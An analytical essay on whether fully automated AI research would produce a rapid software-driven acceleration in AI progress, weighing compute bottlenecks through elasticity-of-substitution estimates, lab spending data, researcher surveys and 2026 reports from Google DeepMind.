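Economic estimates of ρ describe what happens when firms have more workers per machine. They don't cover workers becoming much smarter or thinking much faster, and Davidson expects both during a software explosion. Research depends heavily on ability, so Davidson thinks smarter and faster workers would run into the bottleneck later than a larger number of workers like the current ones.

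The April note cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. This is hard to reconcile with the factory estimate. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labor speeds up progress only 5.7-fold. For a sixfold speedup, replacing median researchers with top ones would have to be worth a 100-fold increase in their number at ρ = −0.2, and a 36-fold increase at ρ = 0. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and the respondents were judging the value of talent in their own profession.

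The CES formula already allows L to grow without limit, so if intelligence only adds to the quantity of thinking, a smarter workforce would reach the ceiling sooner but could not pass it. Intelligence raises the ceiling only if smarter researchers get more out of each unit of compute, by choosing better experiments or learning more from the results. In economic terms, it must make capital more productive as well as labor. This is plausible, and the best human researchers are presumably valuable partly for this reason, but nobody has measured how far the effect extends beyond them.

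The argument is weaker for speed. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast can plan the next experiment sooner, but a training run that takes a week on the available chips still takes a week. As thinking gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of a project's time.

Newer economic research suggests that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital also depends on the kind of capital. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) separates information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital in a panel of European countries. Labor and information technology and intellectual property capital are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, while labor and traditional capital are complements. For all capital combined, the elasticity is below 1 but rising.

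This seems to help Davidson, since a data center has more in common with office computers than with a stamping press. But companies mostly use information technology to do work that people would otherwise do, so it is closer to the compute that runs AI researchers than to the compute that tests their ideas. Historically, cheap computing also replaced expensive workers, whereas a software explosion would need abundant AI thinking to replace scarce computing. A CES function assumes that the elasticity is the same in both directions.

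### Several routes to better AI

The reply Davidson ranks as most important is about the formula's structure. With a negative ρ, the CES function describes a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Davidson thinks AI research might be better described by its strongest link, because a lab has several ways to improve AI and needs only one of them to work. It might learn from small experiments and extrapolate, design much better experiments, build better scaffolding around existing models, or set up a "data flywheel" in which each model helps produce training data for the next. Each route would have its own ρ, and the lab would use whichever makes the best use of abundant thinking, so the bottleneck objection succeeds only if compute limits every route.

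This removes the ceiling in principle, since a single route with a ρ of 0 has none. How soon it would matter depends on how much that route contributes now. Suppose the main route has a ρ of −0.2 and a side route, perhaps scaffolding, has a ρ of 0 but currently produces a twentieth as much progress. Even if each had the whole workforce to itself, at a thousand times today's labor the main route would run at 10 times its current pace, while the side route would add only 1.6 times the main route's current pace. Until labor had grown about 175,000-fold, the main route, which has a ceiling, would still contribute more than the side route.

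The reply also works only if the favorable route goes far enough. Better scaffolding may stop helping once a model's own ability becomes the limit, and a data flywheel still has to train each new model. If the routes depend on one another like this, one can again hold back the others. Davidson points out that the idea also leads back to Jones's explanation of the long run, in which producers switch to methods that suit the inputs they have. The two replies are therefore closer to one argument than two.

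### How Davidson arrives at −0.2 to 0

Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83 to 1. The upper end is the Cobb-Douglas case, which is the long-run value in Jones's account. Davidson sets the lower end separately, by judging how low the maximum speed could plausibly be. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, which rules out a ρ below about −0.3, and a maximum below 30 times "kinda implausible", which sets the limit at about −0.2.

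The replies about measurement, the long run, extrapolation, smarter workers and multiple routes don't provide an estimate of ρ. Together they make it reasonable to set the factory estimates aside, and some suggest that the true value is higher, but they are about as consistent with a ρ of −0.3 as with −0.1. A sceptic could accept all five and still conclude that there is a severe bottleneck by arguing that research would become at most ten times as fast. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could defend a low maximum speed and thinks this option is worth exploring.

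Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0 is also far from the most careful reading of the economic evidence. Its lower end corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83, while the confidence interval for Gechert and colleagues' preferred estimate has an upper bound of 0.6. Only the top of Knoblach and colleagues' range overlaps with Davidson's. The case for −0.2 to 0 therefore depends on AI research being quite different from manufacturing.

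Direct evidence from AI labs, which Erdil and Barnett had lacked, arrived a few months after the April note but doesn't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for total compute is more favorable to an explosion than anything in Davidson's range, while their estimate for near-frontier experiments is less favorable than that range and every estimate in the table above. Most of the disagreement is now about whether progress depends on total compute or on the number of large experiments a lab can run.

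## Whether cheaper experiments offset a fixed stock of chips

Chips matter to research because they run experiments, so the scarce input may be experiments rather than compute. Davidson uses this point in Forethought's April note to answer the bottleneck objection. He argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, provided the AI systems in those experiments stay equally capable. Both inputs to research then grow during a software explosion. Davidson thinks this "completely pulls the rug out" from under the sceptic, who assumed that an essential input was fixed.

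Eth and Davidson had made the same point with an example. If better algorithms let someone train a GPT-3-sized system on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. They add that, for this to offset a fixed stock of chips, the compute needed per experiment has to fall at least as fast as the number of experiments needed for further progress rises.

### Experiment capacity in the August model

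Davidson and Houlden keep experiment compute constant, so their equations leave out the possibility that better software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. The calculations below add this effect and are not theirs. Suppose a lab's capacity for experiments grows as C × S^φ, where S is the level of software and φ (phi) measures the strength of the effect. If φ = 1, each doubling of software doubles the number of experiments the lab can run, and if φ = 0, the number never changes.

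With an elasticity of substitution of one (ρ = 0), replacing C with C × S^φ in the research input changes the returns parameter from λα/β to

r = λ × [α + (1−α)φ] / β

When φ = 1, the bracket equals 1 and r becomes λ/β. With the August medians, r is then 2.4 instead of 1.2, and each doubling of software takes 78% as long as the last instead of 97%.

If ρ is negative, φ matters even more. At φ = 1, labor and experiments grow at the same rate, so labor's share of research input never falls and r stays at 2.4 for any ρ. At φ = 0, the compute limit applies in full. For values in between, labor grows faster than experiments, and research input eventually grows only as fast as experiments do, in proportion to S^φ. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λφ−β), so software progress keeps accelerating only if φ exceeds β/λ, about 0.42.

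| φ | r at ρ = 0 | r at ρ = −0.2, when a lab deploys ASARA | r in the long run, any negative ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The table gives labor and compute equal weights at today's workforce and ignores the decline in r as software nears its limits.

Davidson's "twice as many experiments" suggests φ = 1, but the August paper's units imply a lower value. Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent copies of an AI researcher, and their adjustments convert 1.4 doublings of training efficiency into 4 doublings of software. If only training efficiency reduces the compute an experiment needs, φ is 1.4 ÷ 4, or 0.35. Their doubling times, about 8 or 9 months for training efficiency and 3 months for software as a whole, give about the same value. Some post-training gains,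 such as running models faster, also reduce the compute experiments need, so the true value could be higher.

A φ of 0.35 is below the threshold but would still help. With ρ at −0.2, r would start at about 1.2 when the lab deploys ASARA, and progress would accelerate for about nine doublings of software. Without a fall in the compute needed per experiment, progress would slow from the start. With ρ at −0.4, r would start just below 1.

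#### What past progress already includes

These results are probably too favorable, because they use β from the August medians. The evidence on r comes from years in which better algorithms were already reducing the compute that experiments needed, so ideas probably became harder to find at a faster rate than β = 0.25 implies. Otherwise, software would have improved faster than it did.

Past growth rates determine only the difference β − λ(1−α)φ, which is 0.25 at the August medians. If φ has never changed, β is therefore 0.25 + 0.3φ. At φ = 1, β is 0.55, the returns parameter is 0.6 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.1, and each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, as in the original August model. Lasting acceleration at a negative ρ requires 0.6φ to exceed β, so φ has to be above 0.83 instead of 0.42. The nine doublings of acceleration at φ = 0.35 no longer occur.

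On this reading, cheaper experiments protect an explosion against a negative ρ, though fully only when φ is close to 1, and don't make one more likely than the historical record already suggests. This reading deserves more weight than the table because algorithms did make experiments cheaper in the years the data cover. It is still uncertain, because Davidson and Houlden chose some of their reductions for compute by judgment, and it is unknown how much of this effect those reductions already remove.

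#### Two kinds of efficiency

A single φ also leaves open what determines it. Whitfill, in an online discussion of the study with Wu, worked out a version in which the same research effort improves both the efficiency of running AI researchers and the efficiency of running experiments, and each has its own rate at which ideas get harder to find. If labor and experiments are complements, the kind of efficiency that improves more slowly limits the other. In the August notation, an explosion requires λ to exceed the larger of the two βs, unless ideas get easier to find, which is unlikely.

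This agrees with the threshold for φ. When the same effort drives both kinds of efficiency, φ settles at the β for labor divided by the β for experiments, so φ exceeds β/λ exactly when λ exceeds the β for experiments. Whitfill concluded that whether the inputs are complements matters only if one kind of efficiency has high enough returns and the other does not, and called this an update.

### The objection that only large experiments count

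More efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments at a fixed level of capability, but Davidson anticipates the objection that the useful experiments may be those near the frontier. If each of these uses 1% of the lab's compute, as in Davidson's example, the lab can always run about a hundred of them, however good its algorithms are. Eth and Davidson likewise say in a footnote that once the leading systems are GPT-12-sized, researchers may learn little from experiments on GPT-3-sized systems and may need to train GPT-10-sized ones.

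Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor x for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Better algorithms raise the effective amount of both kinds of compute equally, so the gains cancel out and φ is 0. Whitfill later suggested that a lab might get around this by choosing to "freeze the frontier" and train systems of the same capability with less and less compute, instead of training larger models. The lab would then gain more copies of its AI researchers but not smarter ones, at least for a while, and Whitfill had not worked out the consequences.

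#### Extrapolating from small runs

Davidson first replies that a lab may not need near-frontier experiments, because it can extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of its compute. The main evidence is that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs less than a thousandth the size.

In Whitfill and Wu's ratio, that is an x of about 1,000. A constant x, however large, does not affect whether an explosion occurs, because it raises the number of experiments once and leaves φ at 0. For φ to reach the 0.42 threshold, x would have to grow about 18-fold over the first ten doublings of software and about 320-fold over the first twenty. An experiment that used 1% of a lab's compute at the start would have to be as informative using 0.003% after twenty doublings. The reply depends on extrapolation continuing to improve, and the GPT-4 result shows only how good it was at one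 time.

Predicting how a known design will perform at scale is also easier than finding out which new design will perform best there. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide evidence on the harder task. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They then removed individual improvements from a small model to see how much more compute it needed without them. The improvements they tested accounted for a combined gain of less than tenfold at small scale. After surveying other work, they put the total gain at less than 100-fold.

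They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefits grow with compute. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers. Another is a correction to the rule for dividing extra compute between larger models and more training text. These two changes make up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This result suggests a low φ for small experiments. A gain of less than 100-fold is at most 6.6 doublings, while a 22,000-fold gain is 14.4. So the compute needed for small experiments fell less than half as fast as the compute needed for frontier training, even before converting to the August paper's units.

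The same study also gives some support for extrapolating from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with only about 2 to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute levels of 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage, not far from the 60-fold figure in earlier work. A lab could have seen the transformer's growing advantage in tiny runs, although Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which design to test.

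The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that recommended too little text for large models, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Later work traced the mistake to the use of small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a training setting that should have varied with model size. Researchers could have avoided the last two problems by being more careful, without more chips. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the mistake caused a moderate, 3.7-fold loss of efficiency.

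Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold, while the transformer alone brought a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of all past gains came from advances that need large compute. One of them, multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model uses. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models that had memory to spare, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew.

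That example weakens Davidson's argument less than it seems to, since researchers can calculate memory savings without training anything. The tests are also limited, because Josephson's team ran them at a single size, relied partly on the literature to decide which advances need scale, and left out post-training methods, which often use smaller models.

#### Scarcer experiments, steady progress

Davidson's second reply is that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments.

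Davidson's rough figures are a flat number of near-frontier experiments and a tenfold rise in effective labor over the decade. If the two are equally important today, the CES formula with ρ = −0.4 implies that research input rose about fourfold. If the number of experiments had instead fallen to a third, research input would still have tripled. After the discount for parallel work, research would have sped up about twofold in either case, which could have offset a twofold rise in the difficulty of finding improvements. Steady progress is therefore compatible with a ρ that would put a low ceiling on an explosion.

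The reply refutes the stricter claim that near-frontier experiments were already the only limit ten years ago, but it doesn't show that such experiments won't become the limit when labor rises 900-fold in one step.

Measured progress may also have stayed steady because compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, its measured contribution would have kept rising after 2017 even if researchers had found nothing else as important. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, rather than a steady flow of discoveries, may drive much of the measured trend. Their totals come from extrapolating small runs to 2023 scale, so this result depends on that extrapolation being reliable.

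Josephson objects to both of Davidson's replies. Experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips are small compared with a GPT-4 training run, but they use far more compute than "small" experiments did a few years earlier. Josephson thinks these mid-sized runs probably gave labs enough information to find advances that need scale. If so, progress stayed steady partly because the small experiments labs could run kept getting larger, and that growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

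A later Forethought article on data bottlenecks gives the problem more weight than the April note does. It estimates that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and "very plausibly block" an explosion. The August chain of estimates already includes a similar reduction, a factor of 9/16 for the loss of new hardware scales. The median for r remains 1.2 if both reductions describe the same effect, but falls to 0.6 if the halving is a separate one.

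### What four labs' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They assume that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of research compute and staff for the research it wants to do. If K is research compute, H is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute, then

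ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and the lab responds with about 10% more compute per employee, σ is 1.

In the baseline version, the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, so compute and labor are strong substitutes. The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments and adds the lab's training compute to the equation, and its estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is compatible with zero, the value for perfect complements.

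Both versions describe the same history, in which labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The baseline version uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Since labs spent a larger share on compute as it became cheaper, they were readily switching to it from labor, which implies that the two are substitutes. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a leading model. That price rose faster than wages, so the growing share implies that labs struggled to replace experiments with labor and that the two are complements.

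#### How much the estimates can settle

Chance variation doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates. Even with Whitfill and Wu's wider standard errors, which allow for guesswork in the data, the 95% intervals don't overlap. The baseline's runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 (standard error 0.66), and the second version's runs from about −0.9 to 0.7 (standard error 0.42). Whether cheaper experiments offset a fixed stock of chips therefore depends on which version is right.

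Whitfill and Wu see an advantage in each equation. The baseline uses better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed σ, and it changed σ completely. This is a reason to doubt the baseline, but it doesn't prove the alternative, because an extra variable can make a flawed equation worse.

The second version has a serious data problem because Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different constant ratio would do little harm to the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time would distort them. They warn that the near-frontier estimate in particular "could be badly wrong", since they in effect assume that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

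Because research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices in company-years with similar training compute, and contains no independent information about how many experiments companies ran. The staff figures also include people outside research.

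The estimate for near-frontier experiments hardly changes in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. It is −0.13 without 2024, −0.01 for DeepMind alone, and 0.13 when they use local wages to separate cause from effect. Data from 2020 onwards give −0.77, which is even further below zero, the lowest possible value. Most of these checks keep the assumption about research compute, so their agreement adds only a little support.

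The baseline is more fragile. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49. Davidson's own argument that better algorithms make experiments cheaper matters more. If he is right, the effective price of compute fell faster than the price of chips, and labs responded less strongly to it than the baseline suggests. Whitfill assumed that efficiency doubles every eight months and got a σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper reports the same figure among its checks and calls the estimates qualitatively similar, although the inputs change from substitutes to slight complements.

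A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, well inside Davidson's preferred range, and a speed ceiling of about 270 times today's pace. This estimate of σ can't be distinguished from 1. The ceiling would also rise over time, because the adjustment assumes that experiments keep needing less compute. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on φ, that is, on whether software reduces the compute needed for the experiments that matter.

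Later work has not produced a better estimate of the elasticity. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill assume an elasticity of one and give compute a weight of two-thirds. If φ = 0, this divides all their estimates of r by three, which puts them below 1. Their central estimate for language models, 1.9, would stay above 1 if φ were more than about 0.3, but the lowest of their paper-based estimates, 1.2, would need a φ above 0.75. Two economics papers from autumn 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still cite Whitfill and Wu on this possible bottleneck.

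Ho and Whitfill propose two kinds of experiment that would give more direct evidence. Labs could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, which would show how well thinking can substitute for compute. Labs could also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. This needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it in full.

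## How much faster research would go with the same chips

Data on labs' spending don't settle the value of the elasticity, so Forethought also relies on the judgment of people who do AI research. Davidson and Houlden use such judgments to set the initial speed-up, which is how many times faster software progress becomes when a lab deploys ASARA. Their median is 8 times the 2020 to 2024 pace, with a range of 2 to 32 times.

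Fixed compute lowers the initial speed-up as well as r. ASARA multiplies research labor by 900, but the median speed-up is only 8 because scarce compute and duplicated effort cancel most of the gain. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. The first doubling after deployment would then take about 11 days at their median speed-up, about six and a half weeks at a speed-up of 2, and less than three days at 32. In their simulation, doubling the initial speed halves the length of the whole explosion.

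### Five interviews

Two of the estimates come from interviews, published on Forethought's website, with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, quote the question. In March 2024 the interviewees had to imagine 30 AI copies of each person at their company, working 30 times as fast, and estimate how fast AI progress would then be overall. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of 5. (Davidson and Houlden give the lowest answer as 2.)

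Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software. For software alone to make overall progress five times as fast, it must improve ten times as fast as before, so they record the answer as 10. But the question told the interviewees that compute would keep growing at its recent rate. That growth would still supply half of the old pace, so software would need to improve only nine times as fast. The mismatch matters more than this small correction, because the interviewees were not picturing a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

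The interviewees also estimated the gain from each source separately, such as catching bugs before a run starts, choosing priorities better and testing ideas at smaller scale. Multiplying each person's answers together gives a geometric mean of 14 across the five, which becomes 28 for software. The same five people therefore gave answers almost three times apart, depending on how the interviewer asked. Kokotajlo and Lifland are not surprised, given how uncertain the subject is and how little time the interviewees spent on it. Multiplying can also count one saving twice, because stopping an experiment early saves much less if AI researchers have already shrunk it to a tenth of its size.

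### Working with a tenth of the compute

A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated how much researchers would slow down with less compute. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 0.6 times their usual speed with a tenth of their compute, with answers from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 0.4 because they thought researchers at frontier labs would depend more on compute. They extrapolated that researchers with a thirtieth of their compute would work at 22% of their usual speed. Thinking 30 times as fast would then make research go about 7 times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 to account for having 30 times as many researchers, which gives 21. The factor of 3 was a guess, with a range of 1.5 to 6.

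Davidson and Houlden report that the researchers expected 40% slower progress, which matches the poll's median of 0.6. But the figure of 21 is based on the lowered value of 0.4, which means 60% slower progress. The same calculation would give about 40 with the poll's median, and between about 8 and 90 with the individual answers.

The poll also allows a rough estimate of ρ. The six researchers expected ten times as much compute to make them only 1.18 times as fast. Fitting the CES formula to both medians, which *Takeoff Forecast* does not do, gives a ρ of about −0.58 and a compute weight of about 0.12. That ρ is as low as the estimates from factories, but the ceiling is nearly 40 times today's pace because compute has so little weight in these researchers' work. Six safety researchers are a poor guide to a frontier lab. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the median estimate of the speedup from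 ten times the compute was between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the high end. The fit is mainly useful for showing that strong complementarity is compatible with a high ceiling.

### Adding up the sources of gain

For two hypothetical systems, Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how much each change in a lab's working methods would contribute to the speedup. A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as a company's best coder, 30 times as fast and with 30 copies per researcher, while people still choose the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at the whole job, at the same speed and in the same numbers as the superhuman coder.

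| Source of gain | Superhuman coder | Further gain from a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
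| Better choice of research, from more thinking | none | 2 to 8 |
| Better choice of research, from greater ability | none | 1.5 to 5 |
| Combined speed-up | 5.8, which they round to 5 | 417, including the coder's 5 |

Labs now divide their chips among several teams, because a team with all of them would leave many idle or running unimportant jobs while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that raising one team's share from 20% to 100% today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took almost no time, the same change could make the team about five times as fast.

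Both totals describe systems other than ASARA. Davidson and Houlden think ASARA is probably closer to the superhuman coder, since its copies match a company's average researcher and not its best. The figure of 5 is therefore more relevant to ASARA, although it leaves out any help the coder would give in choosing experiments. Davidson and Houlden also list 417, but note that it belongs to a more capable system. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 417 "feels too high" and used 25 instead, based on the compute poll and an adjusted version of the five interviews.

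Copies of one model may share blind spots, which could also lower the estimate of 21. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a workforce made up of such copies would work at 0.28 to 0.95 times the pace of an equally able but diverse one. The middle of that range would cut the estimate to about 11. ASARA is defined as having the same effect as 30 copies of each different person, so it avoids this loss, but a real lab running one or two models might not.

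### A lab with fewer, slower researchers

Davidson and Houlden also cite a thought experiment that Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland explored. If a frontier lab would progress much more slowly with a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of the normal speed, then the opposite change should make its progress much faster. Davidson and Houlden conclude that the multiplier is big but don't give a number.

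This is a larger version of Greenblatt's company of slow aliens, and the argument again depends on a symmetry that the CES formula lacks. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, before any discount for parallel work, cutting labor 900-fold slows research about 190-fold, but raising labor 900-fold speeds research up less than fivefold.

### What the formula gives

Davidson and Houlden also calculate a speed-up from their median assumptions, with labor's exponent α at 0.5 and the parallel-work discount λ at 0.6. They treat ASARA's two advantages separately:

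- Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace by 30^(αλ), or 30^0.3, which is 2.8. The discount applies because more researchers duplicate more work.
- Thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace by 30^α, or 30^0.5, which is 5.5. The discount doesn't apply because the number of researchers stays the same.

Multiplying the two gives 15. Davidson and Houlden say their simulation uses this model, but the simulation applies λ to the whole research input, so it also discounts faster thinking. Under that law, a 900-fold rise in labor makes progress 900^0.3, or 7.7, times as fast, close to their median of 8.

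Both calculations assume that ρ is 0. The next table repeats them with the CES formula and equal weights. Apart from the 15, which is Forethought's, these calculations are new.

| ρ | Speed-up if the discount applies only to the number of researchers | Speed-up if the discount applies to all research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 7.7 |
| −0.1 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| −0.2 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| −0.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
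| −1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A ρ of −0.2 halves the speed-up from 15 to about 7.5, and a ρ of −0.4 reduces it to about 4. Both results are well within Davidson and Houlden's range, so even with the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing, research would speed up noticeably on the first day. The bottleneck would matter more afterward, as labor's share of research input keeps shrinking. The simulation leaves out this connection because it draws the initial speed-up separately from r, so a run in which scarce compute limits the initial speed-up to 3 can still have a high r.

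The weight on compute affects this estimate even more than ρ does. With ρ at 0, giving compute two-thirds of the weight lowers the speedup from 15x to about 6x, while giving labor 70% raises it to about 45x.

Davidson and Houlden warn that all of these methods may overestimate the speed-up. AI systems less capable than ASARA would already have sped up research and found the easiest improvements, leaving fewer for ASARA. Partly for this reason, they chose a median of 8, which is lower than all of their numerical estimates except the 5 for the superhuman coder.

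### Whether a low ceiling is plausible

In Forethought's April note, Davidson uses judgments of this kind to set the lower limit for ρ at about −0.2, because he finds a speed ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× doubtful.

Davidson reached this view by thinking through what a lab could do with abundant labor and talking to AI researchers about it. The lab could run smaller experiments, optimize every layer of its software, find better ideas for algorithms, and stop experiments as soon as their results were clear. Few of these options exist in manufacturing, where a washing machine factory, for example, has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment. Davidson therefore expects estimates from factories to overstate the bottleneck.

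The five interviews allow a rough check on the ceiling, which can't be lower than the speed-up from a 900-fold rise in labor. Under the formula that gives 15 at ρ = 0, a tenfold software speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and a ceiling of about 400. The lowest answer Davidson and Houlden report is a doubling of overall progress, which means a fourfold software speed-up and corresponds to a ρ of about −0.44 and a ceiling of about 5. The highest answer is more than the formula allows even at ρ = 0. The average answer therefore supports Davidson, but at least one of the five answers fits the ceiling he calls implausible.

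Converting a ceiling into a value of ρ also assumes equal weights. A ceiling of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.18 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and −0.52 if it has 30%. Someone could accept that the ceiling is at least 10 and still believe the manufacturing value of −0.4, as long as compute's weight is below about 40%.

A sceptic who accepts a low ceiling has to explain why the gains in Kokotajlo and Lifland's list don't multiply. Moving chips to the most urgent project, for example, changes which results arrive first but not how many the lab gets. Smaller experiments and early stopping save some of the same compute. If we leave out the gain from moving chips and count the two savings as one, the middle estimates for a superhuman coder multiply to about 1.8 instead of 5.8.

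The value of choosing experiments well is harder to limit. If experiments are the only thing holding research back, a ceiling of 10 means perfect judgment could save 90% of the compute that labs now spend on them, and a ceiling of 30 means about 97%. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers, better choice of experiments contributed a factor of 3.25 to the sixfold gain from having only top staff. On that estimate, the best people could save about 70% of the compute a median team uses. To reach a ceiling of 10, superintelligent researchers would have to be about three times better again at choosing, or find equivalent savings elsewhere. That seems quite likely, which favors Davidson, but it hasn't been measured. The sceptic can reply that many experiments look wasteful only once their results are known.

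### What informed guesses can prove

The estimates of 10, 15, 21 and 28 are similar, but they come from overlapping sources, and people who discuss a question with each other often agree whether or not they are right. The 10 and the 28 come from the same five people. The 21 depends on two guesses by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who used the same interviews for one of their own forecasts. The eight researchers they surveyed were friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Greenblatt and Lifland, who explored the slow-lab thought experiment, also reviewed the August paper.

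None of the respondents had seen anything like a 900-fold rise in research labor. They could draw on experience of a larger team or a tighter compute budget, but these are small changes compared with ASARA. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how a lab could save compute than of how much those methods would achieve together. People who run experiments every day are probably right that many of those experiments are badly designed and that bugs ruin some of them. They could more easily be wrong by a factor of three about the combined effect, and a factor of three separates a ρ of 0 from a ρ of −0.4.

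METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR 2025). They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, to estimate the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The estimates are still guesswork, but they are more useful because anyone can compare them with what follows if AI reaches that level by then.

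### AI research in 2026

AI now does enough of the work at leading labs to provide some direct evidence. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research at Google DeepMind from end to end, but was automating some components with people still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the report puts AI's share of the lab's production code at more than 75%. The share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

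Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded more optimistic in an interview with the *Financial Times* published on November 29. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. The lab released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, describes AI systems helping researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models, but adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own.

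The two accounts are compatible if AI helps with many steps without yet making the whole process much faster. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it assessed acceleration directly. Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of product launches, and four variants of one model family in five weeks don't show that research was moving faster. Neither account describes a fixed stock of chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so any acceleration could partly come from extra compute.

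The October finding does count against one version of the August model. Davidson and Houlden also simulate a gradual approach to ASARA, in which AI first makes software progress 10% faster and the speed-up then grows linearly for five years. If the ramp began when their paper appeared and ends at a speed-up of 8, software progress would have been more than two and a half times as fast by October 2026. Google saw no significant acceleration, so the linear ramp is probably too steep at the beginning, at least for Google. A ramp that starts slowly and steepens later could still reach the same speed-up.

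### Why partial automation reveals little about ASARA

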